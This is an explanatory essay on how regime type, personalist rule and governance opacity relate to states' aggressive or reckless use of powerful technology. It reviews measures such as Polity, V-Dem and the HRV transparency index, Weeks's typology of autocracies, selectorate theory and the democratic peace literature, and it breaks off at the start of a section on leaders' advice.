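# How regime type and governance opacity affect the risk from a state's use of powerful technology

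## What regime type, opacity and recklessness mean, and how they are measured

Political scientists have long studied whether the way a country is governed affects how it treats other countries and its own people. Part of that research is about whether authoritarian rule, official secrecy, weak legal rights and hidden decision-making at the top make a state more likely to use powerful and dangerous technology aggressively or recklessly. The answer is not obvious, because secrecy lets a ruler prepare a surprise attack but can also keep him from learning that his weapons do not work, and voters who can remove a leader for starting a foolish war can also demand one.

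### Four features of government

*Regime type* means the rules, written or not, that decide who holds power in a state and who can remove them. Voters can remove the leaders of a democracy, while in an autocracy that power may belong to a party committee, a group of generals, a royal family or nobody. A *personalist regime* is an autocracy in which the leader controls appointments and the security forces, and no group of insiders can reliably remove him. A leader's *domestic audience* is the voters or insiders who can punish him for a decision. An *audience cost* is the political damage he suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down.

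Rulers who fear a coup often reorganize the army and security services to keep them from uniting against the ruler. This practice, called *coup-proofing*, tends to make the forces worse at fighting. The same fear creates a *loyalty-competence trade-off* in appointments, where the ruler must choose between able subordinates who could overthrow him and loyal ones who serve him less well.

*Governance opacity* is how little citizens, courts, the press and other states can find out about what a government does. *Elite opacity*, a narrower term, is how little anyone outside the top leadership can find out about who decides, on what advice and for what reasons. Both are distinct from legal rights, which determine whether a person can criticise the state, organise against it, or get a court to stop it.

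Real states combine these features in many ways. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out of office in October 1964, when Soviet citizens had no free press and no practical way to take the state to court. Singapore publishes detailed economic statistics, yet one party has governed it since 1959 and the law restricts protest. British voters can dismiss a government, but the records of its cabinet discussions normally stay closed for twenty years. China's government publishes many regulations and a lot of data, but outsiders learn almost nothing about how the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men at the top of the Communist Party, makes decisions. Israel holds competitive elections, but it has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, and it applies military law to Palestinians in the West Bank who cannot vote in those elections.

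Separating these features matters because each explanation of dangerous behaviour depends on a particular one. Publishing the budget will not help if the problem is that nobody can punish the leader, and a term limit may not help if officials are too frightened to tell the leader bad news.

### Aggressive use, reckless use and powerful technology

*Aggressive use* is the deliberate use of a technology to attack, threaten or coerce. Use is *reckless* when the user accepts a large risk of harm through poor information, weak safeguards or indifference to who is harmed. A drone strike ordered after careful checks is aggressive but not necessarily reckless. Growing a lethal pathogen in a laboratory with faulty air filters is reckless even if nobody is attacked. Releasing self-spreading malware against an enemy, with no means of containing it, is both aggressive and reckless.

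Recklessness is much harder to observe. It depends on what officials knew or could have found out when they made a decision, and a reckless decision that happens to turn out well leaves no disaster to investigate. Counting disasters therefore underestimates recklessness everywhere, and probably most where the government can also hide disasters.

Powerful technology here covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyber tools for breaking into or damaging computer systems, drones, and advanced AI, meaning systems that can do skilled work with little supervision. A nuclear arsenal takes a large industrial programme and can destroy cities, while small drones are cheap and dozens of states have them. But all of these technologies let a few officials do harm that would once have needed many more people's cooperation.

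### How researchers score regimes

The Polity project scores countries from −10 to +10, with higher scores for more democratic states, according to the Pew Research Center's guide to democracy ratings. Researchers commonly treat a score of +6 or above as a democracy. The score combines how a country chooses its chief executive, how tightly other institutions constrain that executive, and how open political competition is. The Center for Systemic Peace, the American research group that maintains Polity, says it "measures political practices rather than promises or proclamations".

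Polity scores barely reflect legal rights. The Center for Systemic Peace's *United States*, a dated list of every code the project has assigned to the country, gives it a perfect +10 from 1829 to 1850, when more than two million people there were enslaved and women could not vote in national elections. Polity is therefore the wrong measure for studying how rights affect a state's behaviour.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy more broadly. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections, universal suffrage, and freedom of speech and association with checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. Country experts score most of the underlying indicators, typically with five or more experts for each, and V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range for every estimate.

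The project also sorts countries into four classes. Closed autocracies have no real multiparty elections for the top offices, and electoral autocracies hold them unfairly. Electoral democracies hold fair ones, and liberal democracies also have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. The totals are 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Studies that divide countries into democracies and autocracies are subject to the same uncertainty, but they usually don't report it.

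The indices agree fairly well for most countries, but they disagree sharply about the United States in 2025. V-Dem lowered its liberal score from 0.75 to 0.57, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62, ranking it 51st of 179 countries and classing it as an electoral democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 7.65 out of 10 and called it a "flawed democracy", according to the Pew Research Center. Polity lowered it from +8 to 0, well outside the democratic range. Polity's coders did not change the score for how the executive is chosen, but they cut the score for constraints on the executive from 7, the top of that scale, to 1, the bottom. They dated the change to 20 January 2025, the day an elected president took office, and the Center for Systemic Peace lists a successful coup on the same day.

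V-Dem is the better guide here. Its score combines several independent judgements and describes the situation at the end of the year, while Polity's coders recorded every constraint on the executive as gone on the first day of the term, before Congress and the courts had been tested. Still, both indices show the damage in the checks on the executive rather than in elections.

These scales capture little of how autocracies differ from one another. The political scientist Barbara Geddes classified autocracies by who controls policy and appointments. She labelled a regime military if the officer corps did, single-party if a ruling party did, and personalist if one man and his circle did. Mixed cases were labelled hybrids, and later versions of the data added monarchies. Each regime keeps one label for as long as it lasts.

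In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), a study of which autocracies start conflicts, Jessica Weeks classified regimes by whether insiders could restrain the leader and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. She built an index for each from yes-or-no questions of the kind Geddes had used. Eight questions measure personalism, including whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether he personally controls the security forces, whether the top party body merely approves what he wants, and whether he has broken up the normal military hierarchy. Five more measure military rule, including whether the leader is or was a senior officer and whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defence. A regime's score on each index is the share of answers that point towards personalism or military rule, and Weeks set the cutoff at 0.5 for both. Combining the two indices gives her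 four kinds of autocracy.

| | Insiders can constrain the leader (low personalism) | The leader is unconstrained (high personalism) |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine | Boss |
| **Military** | Junta | Strongman |

The cut-off is blunt because one disputed answer can change a regime's classification from machine to junta. With five questions, two answers that indicate military rule give a score of 0.4, and three give 0.6. The method's advantage is that researchers can reclassify a country when its leadership changes.

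The Soviet Union shows how the choice of coding changes the classification of major events. Geddes codes it as a single-party regime throughout, since the Communist Party never gave up its monopoly. Weeks codes it as a boss regime, with an unchecked leader, under Stalin and as a machine, with a constrained leader, after him. Stalin controlled the secret police, had much of the Red Army's high command shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, and faced no body that could have voted him out. His successors could be voted out, as Khrushchev was in 1964. The Berlin blockade of 1948 and the first Soviet atomic test a year later therefore count as the acts of a party regime in Geddes's data and of an unchecked ruler in Weeks's. Weeks's coding places the 1962 decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba under a machine, which shows that constrained leaders can gamble too.

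Even a regime label that changes with each leader doesn't capture a leader's gradual gain in power. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, the political scientist Joseph Wright used dozens of recorded features of dictatorships to estimate scores for party dominance, military rule and personalism, all of which can change over time. If a ruler begins as first among equals and takes over the security services in his tenth year, the personalism score rises at that point, without the country needing a new label. Wright also found that these three dimensions are statistically independent of the usual scales of democracy and autocracy, so knowing how undemocratic a state is reveals little about how far one man dominates it. Comparisons of democracies with "autocracies" therefore treat as one group governments that may have little in common beyond the lack of free elections.

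Work on economic growth suggests that the distinction between personalist and other autocracies does not depend on one scholar's coding. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared growth across regimes using eight codings of autocracy and six measures of personalism. In every comparison where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. Findings about growth are only indirect evidence about war, but few studies of conflict have checked their categories so thoroughly.

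Elected leaders can also gather personal power. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, built an index of personalism for the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. "Personalism" can therefore be a trait of any government, while "personalist regime" refers only to autocracies.

### How researchers score openness

Transparency has no agreed meaning. Researchers have used the word to mean access to government deliberations, access to records, clarity of regulations and freedom of the press. In 2014, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland chose a narrower, countable measure based on whether a government reports economic and social data to the World Bank. Their index, known as HRV after their initials, covered 240 statistical series in 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 and did not rely on expert opinion.

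Simply adding up the reported series would mislead, because some figures are easy to produce and others are costly or embarrassing. The index instead treats transparency as a hidden quantity that makes reporting more likely:

*probability that a country reports a series = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + β × transparency))*

Here δ reflects how commonly countries report that series, and β reflects how well reporting it predicts that a country reports the others. If δ = 0 and β = 1, a country with a transparency score of 0 has a 50% chance of reporting the series, a country at +1 has a 73% chance, and a country at −1 has a 27% chance. If β were 0 instead, all three would have a 50% chance, and whether a country reported the series would not be evidence of its openness. The model estimates the values that best fit all the reported and missing data.

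Missing figures are hard to interpret. A blank cell may mean that officials refused to publish, that a poor country's statistical office could not collect the figure, that the figure failed international checks, or just that it is late. In *Measuring Transparency, Again*, Hollyer, Ge and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the index from a newer download and extended it to 2015 and to 149 countries. For the years that both versions cover, about a tenth of the figures were present in one download and absent from the other. Late reporting explained most of the worldwide fall in openness that the original index had shown from 2008, which had seemed to result from the financial crisis. The World Bank had not yet filled in figures that governments sent late. In the typical country, the two versions had a correlation of 0.90 before 2008, but over the next three years they moved in opposite directions, with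 a correlation of −0.64. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether a given country has just become more secretive, though it is a reasonable guide to which countries are more open than others.

In earlier work, which they repeated with the new version, Hollyer and colleagues found that autocracies that disclose more data are more likely to fall to mass protest and less likely to suffer coups. Openness and removability are therefore separate but related features, because what the public knows affects whether a ruler has more to fear from protest or from a coup.

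The index is a distant proxy for openness about dangerous technology. A government can report every series on schedule while concealing a weapons laboratory, and the index counts a false figure as disclosure if it passes the checks. The method can be used on narrower subjects, and *Measuring Debt Transparency in Developing Countries* (Bau, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied it to gaps in debt reporting for 113 countries. But it needs a standard form that every government is supposed to fill in, and few such forms cover military programmes. The closest are the annual declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange, and a missing declaration is just as hard to interpret as a missing growth rate.

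Elite opacity has no standard index. Researchers rely on memoirs, defectors, leaks and archives, which often become available only decades later. Relying on these sources also makes scores for personalism less reliable. A coder has to know what happens in a politburo's meetings to judge whether it merely approves the leader's wishes, and has to guess more when the leadership is more closed.

### How researchers count conflicts

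The usual unit is the *militarized interstate dispute*, a recorded case in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Disputes range from threats to full wars, and most kill few people or none. The initiator is the state that makes the first military move, which is not necessarily the state that caused the quarrel.

To study who starts disputes, researchers list *directed pairs* of states for each year. India towards Pakistan is one entry and Pakistan towards India is another, so a world of 150 states produces 22,350 entries a year. In nearly all of them, no dispute starts. Researchers can use this data to test the *monadic* claim, that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone, separately from the *dyadic* claim, that they are peaceful only towards each other. A democracy that often attacks autocracies and never attacks democracies would fit the dyadic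 claim and count against the monadic one.

Results commonly appear as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose one type of regime starts a dispute in 1 of every 1,000 entries and another in 2 of every 1,000. Dividing the second type's odds by the first's gives an odds ratio of almost exactly 2. Because disputes are rare in this example, the second type is also about twice as likely to start one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds. If the margin of error around a ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

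An odds ratio exaggerates the change in probability when an event is common. A rise from 50% to 67% has an odds ratio of about 2, although the event has become only a third more likely. A large ratio can also describe a small danger, since doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000 raises it to only 2 in 1,000.

### The problem of few cases

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nord and colleagues classify five of them as autocracies now (China, North Korea, Russia, India and Pakistan) and four as democracies (the United States, Israel, Britain and France). If India were counted as a democracy, as it is in most datasets for 1974 and 1998, when it tested its weapons, democracies would be the majority. The only state that has used nuclear weapons in war, the United States, was a democracy, and no other country had them at the time. Nobody can calculate a rate from so few cases. Counting each state once per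 year produces several hundred rows of data, but the rows aren't independent, because a country's institutions mostly stay the same from year to year and several of the nine armed themselves in response to one another. The record for advanced AI is even shorter, and much of what governments do with it is secret.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from related behaviour that is common enough to count, such as border clashes, weapons programmes, cyberattacks, the killing of civilians and industrial accidents. Using it means assuming that whatever makes a government careless or belligerent in these cases has the same effect when the stakes are far higher. The assumption is fairly safe for drones and cyber tools, since states use them often and at little risk to themselves. It is least safe for nuclear weapons. A dictator who would lose nothing at home from a failed border raid could lose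 his life in a nuclear exchange, and data on border raids cannot show how much that fear restrains him.

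## Who can punish a leader for starting a conflict

A country loses lives and money in a failed war, but the leader who ordered it suffers personally only if somebody can punish him. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 and lost them again in June. General Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers forced him from the presidency within days, and he later went to prison. Saddam Hussein lost a much larger war over Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another twelve years, until a foreign army removed him. Voters could not dismiss either dictator, but other generals and admirals could remove Galtieri, and Saddam had made sure that nobody in Iraq had that power over him.

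### How an audience changes the decision

Jessica Weeks developed *Strongmen and Straw Men* into a book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, reviewed at length. She breaks the choice to fight into four judgements: what the leader would gain by winning rather than relying on diplomacy, what the fighting would cost whatever the result, what defeat would cost, and how likely he is to win. A simple formula combines them:

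*value of fighting = p × G − (1 − p) × L − C*

Here p is the chance of victory, G is the leader's gain from winning, L is his loss from defeat and C is the cost of fighting. G, L and C measure only the effects on the leader himself, and staying at peace is worth zero. He fights if his expected payoff is positive, which happens when p is greater than (L + C) / (G + L).

Suppose G is 10 and C is 1. If defeat would barely hurt the leader, so that L is only 2, he will fight when his chance of victory is above 25%. If he would probably lose office after a defeat, so that L is 10, he will fight only when that chance is above 55%. The country's losses are the same in both cases, but in the second the audience makes the leader bear more of them.

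Insiders can punish a leader for a war only if they learn that it went badly, blame him for it, and act together before he can stop them. Personalist rule usually prevents them from acting together. A ruler who appoints every minister and controls the secret police can arrest people who discuss replacing him before they gather more support.

Whether an audience restrains a leader depends as much on what it wants as on its power to punish him. Weeks argues that military officers are more inclined than civilians to see the status quo as threatening, to expect force to work and to doubt diplomacy. They may also benefit from larger military budgets. A junta therefore restrains its leader less than a civilian party committee does, since its members share his optimism about the chance of winning and see less value in negotiating.

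She adds that the men who win unchecked power tend to be unusually ambitious and violent to begin with, which is a separate reason to expect trouble from personalist rulers. If that were the whole explanation, giving such a man a politburo would achieve little unless it could actually remove him.

### How selectorate theory differs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offered another theory of accountability, *selectorate theory*, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in power. He can reward the coalition with private benefits, such as jobs and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as security.

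Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units of patronage to hand out, and each citizen would lose 5 units if the country lost a war. If his coalition has ten members, each receives 100 units and has good reason to keep supporting him after a defeat, since a successor might give the patronage to others. If the coalition has a million members, each receives a thousandth of a unit, and losing the war matters far more to them than losing the patronage. Leaders with large coalitions should therefore pick wars they expect to win and spend heavily on winning them. This makes democracies reluctant to fight each other, because both sides would fight hard. A weak dictatorship lacks this deterrent, so under this theory democracies have little reason to avoid attacking it.

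The two accounts disagree most about one-party states. In selectorate theory, a Communist politburo is a tiny winning coalition drawn from a party of millions, so each member is easy to replace and therefore especially loyal. Its leader should be able to survive a failed war almost as easily as a personalist dictator. Weeks expects him to behave much more like an elected president, provided that the politburo can vote him out. Selectorate theory also gives no special reason to expect trouble from a coalition of generals, because it doesn't distinguish soldiers from other supporters.

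### Testing the four kinds of autocracy

Weeks tested her account on disputes between directed pairs of states from 1946 to 1999, with democracies as the baseline. With all her controls included, the coefficients were −0.459 for machines, 0.515 for juntas, 0.649 for bosses and 0.832 for strongmen. Exponentiating them gives odds ratios of about 0.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3, respectively.

Taken at face value, the results show that machines, which are civilian regimes with powerful insiders, started fewer disputes than otherwise similar democracies. Weeks concluded more cautiously that machines are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Even that is a problem for selectorate theory, because it means a small group of insiders can restrain a leader about as well as an electorate can.

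The gap between personalist regimes and democracies is much smaller under a stricter test. A model with *fixed effects* compares each directed pair of states only with itself at other times. For example, it compares Iraq's aggression towards Iran before and after Iraq's regime changed, which controls for permanent features of the two countries, such as geography and old grievances. In that model the boss coefficient falls to 0.321 and the strongman coefficient to 0.287, which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.4 and 1.3. The strongmen's excess odds fall from 130% to 33%.

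Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the kinds of countries that end up with personalist rulers. But the fixed-effects estimates are also limited. They compare each state with its own past, so they rely on states whose type of government changed during the period, and regimes change slowly. The true effect could lie between the two sets of estimates, but the smaller ones are the safer guide to what would happen if a particular country changed its regime.

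The sample leaves out nearly three-fifths of autocratic country-years because they fall outside Weeks's four categories. Alex Weisiger, a reviewer in Reiter and colleagues, counted 2,053 country-years in those categories, 1,475 in new or unstable regimes, and 1,446 in other stable autocracies, mostly monarchies. Iran after 1979 and the Gulf monarchies arguably have audiences of clerics or princes, and moving them into the machine category could change the result.

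Weisiger also noticed that 387 of the 627 machine years belonged to communist states. Communist leaders might have avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side, regardless of whether their colleagues could punish them. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, since the peaceful record came mainly from non-communist machines such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. That makes ideology a less likely explanation, but it also means the best evidence about machines comes from countries quite unlike China or the Soviet Union.

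### Do soldiers start more conflicts?

Military regimes may fight more because they govern countries with dangerous neighbours. A state with a disputed border needs a large army, and a large army is well placed to seize power. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals, but found no systematic link between territorial rivalry and other kinds of autocracy.

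Kim then studied who started disputes from 1946 to 2000, using 849,862 yearly observations of directed pairs of states. Before he accounted for rivalries, juntas' odds of starting a dispute were 1.46 times those of machines, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When he accounted for territorial rivalries, the ratio fell to 1.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, when he separated disputes by subject, military regimes started more disputes than party regimes over territory but no more over anything else, which is hard to explain if officers simply like using force.

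The table converts his coefficients into odds ratios, again with democracies at 1. His last set of estimates accounts for territorial rivalries and lasting differences between pairs. Ratios in that kind of model tend to be further from 1, so the ranking within each column is more informative than differences in size between columns.

| Regime | Weeks, all controls | Kim, without rivalries | Kim, with territorial rivalries and pair differences |
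|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Boss | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Strongman | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Monarchy | not included | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Bosses are prone to start disputes in every column, and this holds when Kim uses only disputes that involved force. His fixed-effects results also resemble those in the last column, so fixed effects weaken the boss effect in Weeks's data but not in his. Strongmen are a problem for the accountability theory because they are as free of domestic constraint as bosses but start disputes at about the same rate as machines once rivalries are taken into account. Something other than the lack of a domestic audience must explain the difference between bosses and strongmen, and nobody has convincingly identified it.

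Machines also look worse in Kim's data, where the last column shows them as clearly more belligerent than democracies, contrary to Weeks's main finding. The coding may explain some of this. Kim's machine category includes regimes that mix party and personal rule, and because it follows Geddes's fixed labels, it also includes Stalin's last years.

Kim's treatment of rivalry is also flawed. One of his two measures defines rivals as states that have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues, so it partly measures the conflict he is trying to explain. If a junta repeatedly starts disputes with a neighbour, it creates a rivalry, and controlling for that rivalry hides the junta's responsibility. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen themselves at home. Still, his results give little reason to think officers in government are dangerous in themselves,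 and much more reason to worry about civilian rulers whom nobody can remove.

### When the audience wants a war

The formula above assumes that a leader who stays at peace keeps his job. Hein Goemans, another reviewer in Reiter and colleagues, points out that this is often false, and that when it is, an audience can push a leader into a war he would otherwise avoid.

If the leader who would lose 10 units in a defeat has a 40% chance of victory, fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 − 1, or −3, so he prefers peace, which is worth zero. His choice can change if his colleagues might overthrow him even without a war, he would lose 10 units in that case too, and a victory would save him. With a 50% chance of a coup, peace is worth −5 and war is still worth −3, so he prefers war, as he does whenever the chance of a coup is above 30%. A leader who already expects to be overthrown has little more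 to lose from defeat, because his colleagues cannot punish him twice.

Goemans thinks Galtieri was in roughly this position. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, had supported Galtieri's rise to the presidency on condition that he act on the Falklands, and delay risked a split in the junta. The record across South America also gave Galtieri grounds to fear punishment, although Weeks had played this fear down because few of his predecessors in Argentina had suffered after leaving office. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost power between 1945 and 1982, Goemans counts about 38% as irregular removals, such as coups, and 76% of the leaders removed this way suffered severe punishment, usually exile.

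Weisiger reads the invasion as a reasonable gamble that failed. British officials had privately said they would give up the islands if the islanders agreed, and Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home to retake them. The same junta accepted a diplomatic process with Chile over the Beagle Channel that had gone against Argentina, which is evidence against the idea that its members always preferred force. One war is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations, but it does show that a leader who fears his colleagues will not necessarily be cautious.

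Civilian rulers can also face military audiences. Alexander Downes, also in Reiter and colleagues, uses Imperial Japan as his main example. A Japanese prime minister had more to fear from opposing a war than from losing one. The constitution let the army or navy bring down a civilian cabinet by withdrawing a minister, and in 1931 the Kwantung Army started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders.

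Civilian leaders who answer to military officers may be common. Soldiers carried out 260 of the 501 irregular removals of leaders in the dataset Downes cites, and juntas are too rare to account for many of them. Weeks replied that she classifies a constrained regime by who belongs to its audience, so a regime whose civilian leader answers to officers counts as a junta. She agreed that her argument about machines assumes firm civilian control of the army.

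Weeks classified China after 1976 as a machine. In his introduction to the roundtable, Dan Reiter inferred from this that Beijing was generally unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. The inference holds only while Chinese civilians control the army and can remove their leader. Xi Jinping's abolition of the presidential term limit in 2018 and his repeated purges of generals make it doubtful that they can still remove him.

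### Revolutions that produce dictators

Countries that have recently had a revolution are unusually likely to fight other states. Earlier research had shown that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions also often end in personalist rule, and that the ones that did were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that produced other kinds of government.

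This comparison helps to separate a leader's character from his freedom to act. Revolutionary leaders in general may want to overturn the existing order and be willing to take risks, but those who still face powerful colleagues start fewer conflicts. However, unchecked power isn't distributed among them at random, because the most ruthless may be both the most likely to eliminate their colleagues and the most likely to attack their neighbours. The finding therefore strengthens the case that constraints reduce conflict, but it doesn't rule out that personalist regimes fight because of who leads them.

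### Are democracies more peaceful?

There is only weak evidence for the monadic claim that democracies start few conflicts with any kind of state. The simplest account of accountability predicts this because voters are the largest audience that can punish a leader. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) reviews the main studies, including a 1989 analysis by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali covering 1816 to 1976. Maoz and Abdolali found that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, though they were less likely to escalate them to war. Democracies also started conflicts with non-democracies.

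Later data on international crises show a similar pattern. *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) records who started crises from 1951 to 2006, using yearly observations of pairs of states in which one is the potential initiator and the other the target. Democracies started crises in about 3 of every 10,000 observations, and full autocracies in about 5. The rate for partly authoritarian states, with Polity scores from −5 to 0, was also about 3. These raw rates do not adjust for wealth or dangerous neighbours, but they give little sign of a large difference in how inclined these regimes are to start crises.

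The dyadic claim, that democracies rarely fight each other, has much stronger support. In 1964 Dean Babst went through a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Researchers argue about whether both sides were democracies in borderline cases, such as the war between Britain and the United States in 1812, but few dispute the general pattern.

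Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tested whether a hidden cause could explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Wealth, for example, might make countries both democratic and peaceful, even if democracy itself had no effect on conflict. To account for the whole pattern, a hidden cause would need to have a large effect on conflict and, by Imai and Lo's calculation, be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs. By this measure, the finding is about five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

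One explanation for why the restraint would apply only between democracies is that they extend to each other the habits of compromise they practise at home. Another is that elections make a leader's threats more believable. Goldsmith and colleagues emphasise political competition. A leader with viable opponents expects them to criticise any foreign policy mistake, and they can criticise a conflict with another democracy on three grounds: the target seemed legitimate, was probably willing to negotiate, and was likely to fight well. The leader can defend a war against a dictator more easily on all three grounds.

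Political competition also fills a gap in selectorate theory, because members of a large coalition cannot punish a leader for a failed policy if no one can tell them it failed. Goldsmith and colleagues cite Peru as an example. Peru never started a conflict with Ecuador when Peruvian politics were highly competitive and Ecuador was a democracy, but when Peruvian politics were less competitive, it has started three since their 1941 war.

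Opinion surveys support part of this account. American, British and Chinese respondents are all less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise similar autocracy. Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, see the Chinese result as a problem. If publics everywhere disapprove of attacking democracies, autocracies should avoid attacking them too, but the data do not show this. Goldsmith answers that disapproval restrains a leader only where an organised opposition can use it against him. That seems right, and it suggests that the same opinion has different effects in Beijing and London because the effect depends on whether the leader can be removed.

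### Trade, shared interests and reverse causation

Several researchers attribute the peace between democracies to something other than their form of government. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that it comes from capitalism, because conquest brings little profit when wealth consists of skills and finance rather than land, and because states with open financial markets can signal and settle disagreements without force. Others point to the alliances and shared interests of the Cold War, when most democracies were on the same side.

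Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought, including the Trent affair of 1861, which began when a Union warship took two Confederate envoys off a British ship. He found that calculations of power and national interest prevented war, and that neither public opinion nor parliamentary debate showed much reluctance to fight a fellow democracy. In reply to such arguments, John Owen argued that the democratic peace depends on whether states see each other as liberal, regardless of their constitutions. His version explains more of the apparent exceptions, but it is harder to refute because a scholar can always look for evidence that one side doubted the other was liberal.

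The economic argument has weaker statistical support. In an appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo tested whether Gartzke's trade and finance variables were strong enough to explain the peace between democracies, decade by decade and under two definitions of democracy. Only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough, and only under one of the definitions. They could not test financial openness in the 1950s because there were no data.

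Peace might also cause democracy. Governments with hostile neighbours build large armies and concentrate power, and both make democracy less likely to take hold. Settled borders would then lead to both free elections and peaceful relations. Kim applied the same reasoning to juntas, and it is historically plausible.

Controlling for more variables doesn't necessarily settle these arguments, as Chiba and Gartzke explain. Suppose the effect of democracy disappears once a researcher controls for trade. If trade makes countries both democratic and peaceful, democracy didn't cause the peace. If democracy increases trade and trade prevents war, democracy did cause the peace, and controlling for trade hides its effect. The statistics look the same in both cases, so two researchers can run the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

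Chiba and Gartzke tried to avoid the problem with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how likely a country is to be democratic without affecting war in any other way. They chose the fertility rate, because lower fertility gives women more time for education, work and politics, and often precedes a transition to democracy. They studied 34,312 yearly observations of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010.

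The ordinary model reproduced the democratic peace, estimating that a democracy was about half as likely as an autocracy to start a dispute with a democratic neighbour. Using the coefficients from the model that used fertility, the democracy was instead about 60% more likely than the autocracy to start one.

The result depends on the assumption that fertility affects conflict only through democracy. That is hard to believe completely, because falling fertility also changes a country's age structure, schooling and labour force. In three checks, Chiba and Gartzke found that fertility did not predict whether a country had a female leader once they accounted for democracy, did not depend on past conflicts, and had no clear link to conflict among countries whose regimes seemed not to respond to it. These checks could have revealed a problem with using fertility as an instrument, but passing them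 does not prove that the assumption holds. The result also applies only to countries that became democratic because fertility fell, which may behave differently from old democracies such as Sweden.

The study is still useful for its ordinary estimate, a halving of disputes between democratic neighbours. By Imai and Lo's logic, a hidden cause would need to be only about twice as common among democratic pairs to explain away that difference. Their figure of 47 therefore shouldn't be applied to minor disputes between countries that share a border, where settled borders alone might explain the effect.

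In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett corrected the data and tests behind several challenges to the democratic peace and found that the pattern survived. In the corrected data, pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies in the world grew after 1816, whereas critics had claimed that the peace weakened as democracy spread. On balance, democracy probably reduces conflict between democracies, but it does not protect autocracies. The reduction is much more certain for wars than for small disputes.

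### Why democracies fight dictators

Personalist rulers are targets of conflict as well as initiators. The political scientist Madison Schramm found that liberal democracies are more likely to attack personalist regimes than to attack other autocracies, even though personalist regimes are no more likely than others to attack democracies (described in Macdonald, 2025, *A new book asks*).

Schramm's explanation is that people find it easier to blame an individual than a committee, and give more weight to vivid information about a person than to abstract facts about a government. Since the Second World War, democratic leaders have also tended to see a dictator as another Hitler and themselves as the people who must stop him. These psychological tendencies produce anger, which makes people more willing to take risks, whereas fear makes them more cautious. Schramm's two main cases are the Suez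 crisis of 1956, when British and American leaders fixated on Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and the Gulf War of 1991. The Gulf War began a long American preoccupation with removing Saddam Hussein that ended in the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Accountability offers a less emotional explanation. Weeks found that bosses and strongmen lose their wars significantly more often than democracies do, so an elected leader who wants a winnable war has good reason to fight one of them. The war is also easier to defend against domestic critics when the enemy is a single notorious villain. Both explanations could be true. An opposition that asks hard questions should reduce wars that start in anger, but may do little about a war that most voters expect to be just and to bring few losses.

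The Suez crisis suggests that anger alone was not enough to make Britain withdraw from Egypt. Britain had invaded with France and Israel. President Dwight Eisenhower, who faced an election within days, opposed the invasion and used American financial pressure to make the British leave.

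## What leaders are told before they decide

A leader who expects to lose office after a failed war has good reason to avoid one, but he also has to recognise in advance that a war is likely to fail. The formula for the value of fighting depends heavily on p, the chance of victory. A leader cannot inspect every regiment or read every intercepted message, so to estimate p he relies on officers, diplomats and spies whose careers and, in some regimes, lives depend on him.

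### How fear changes the value of advice

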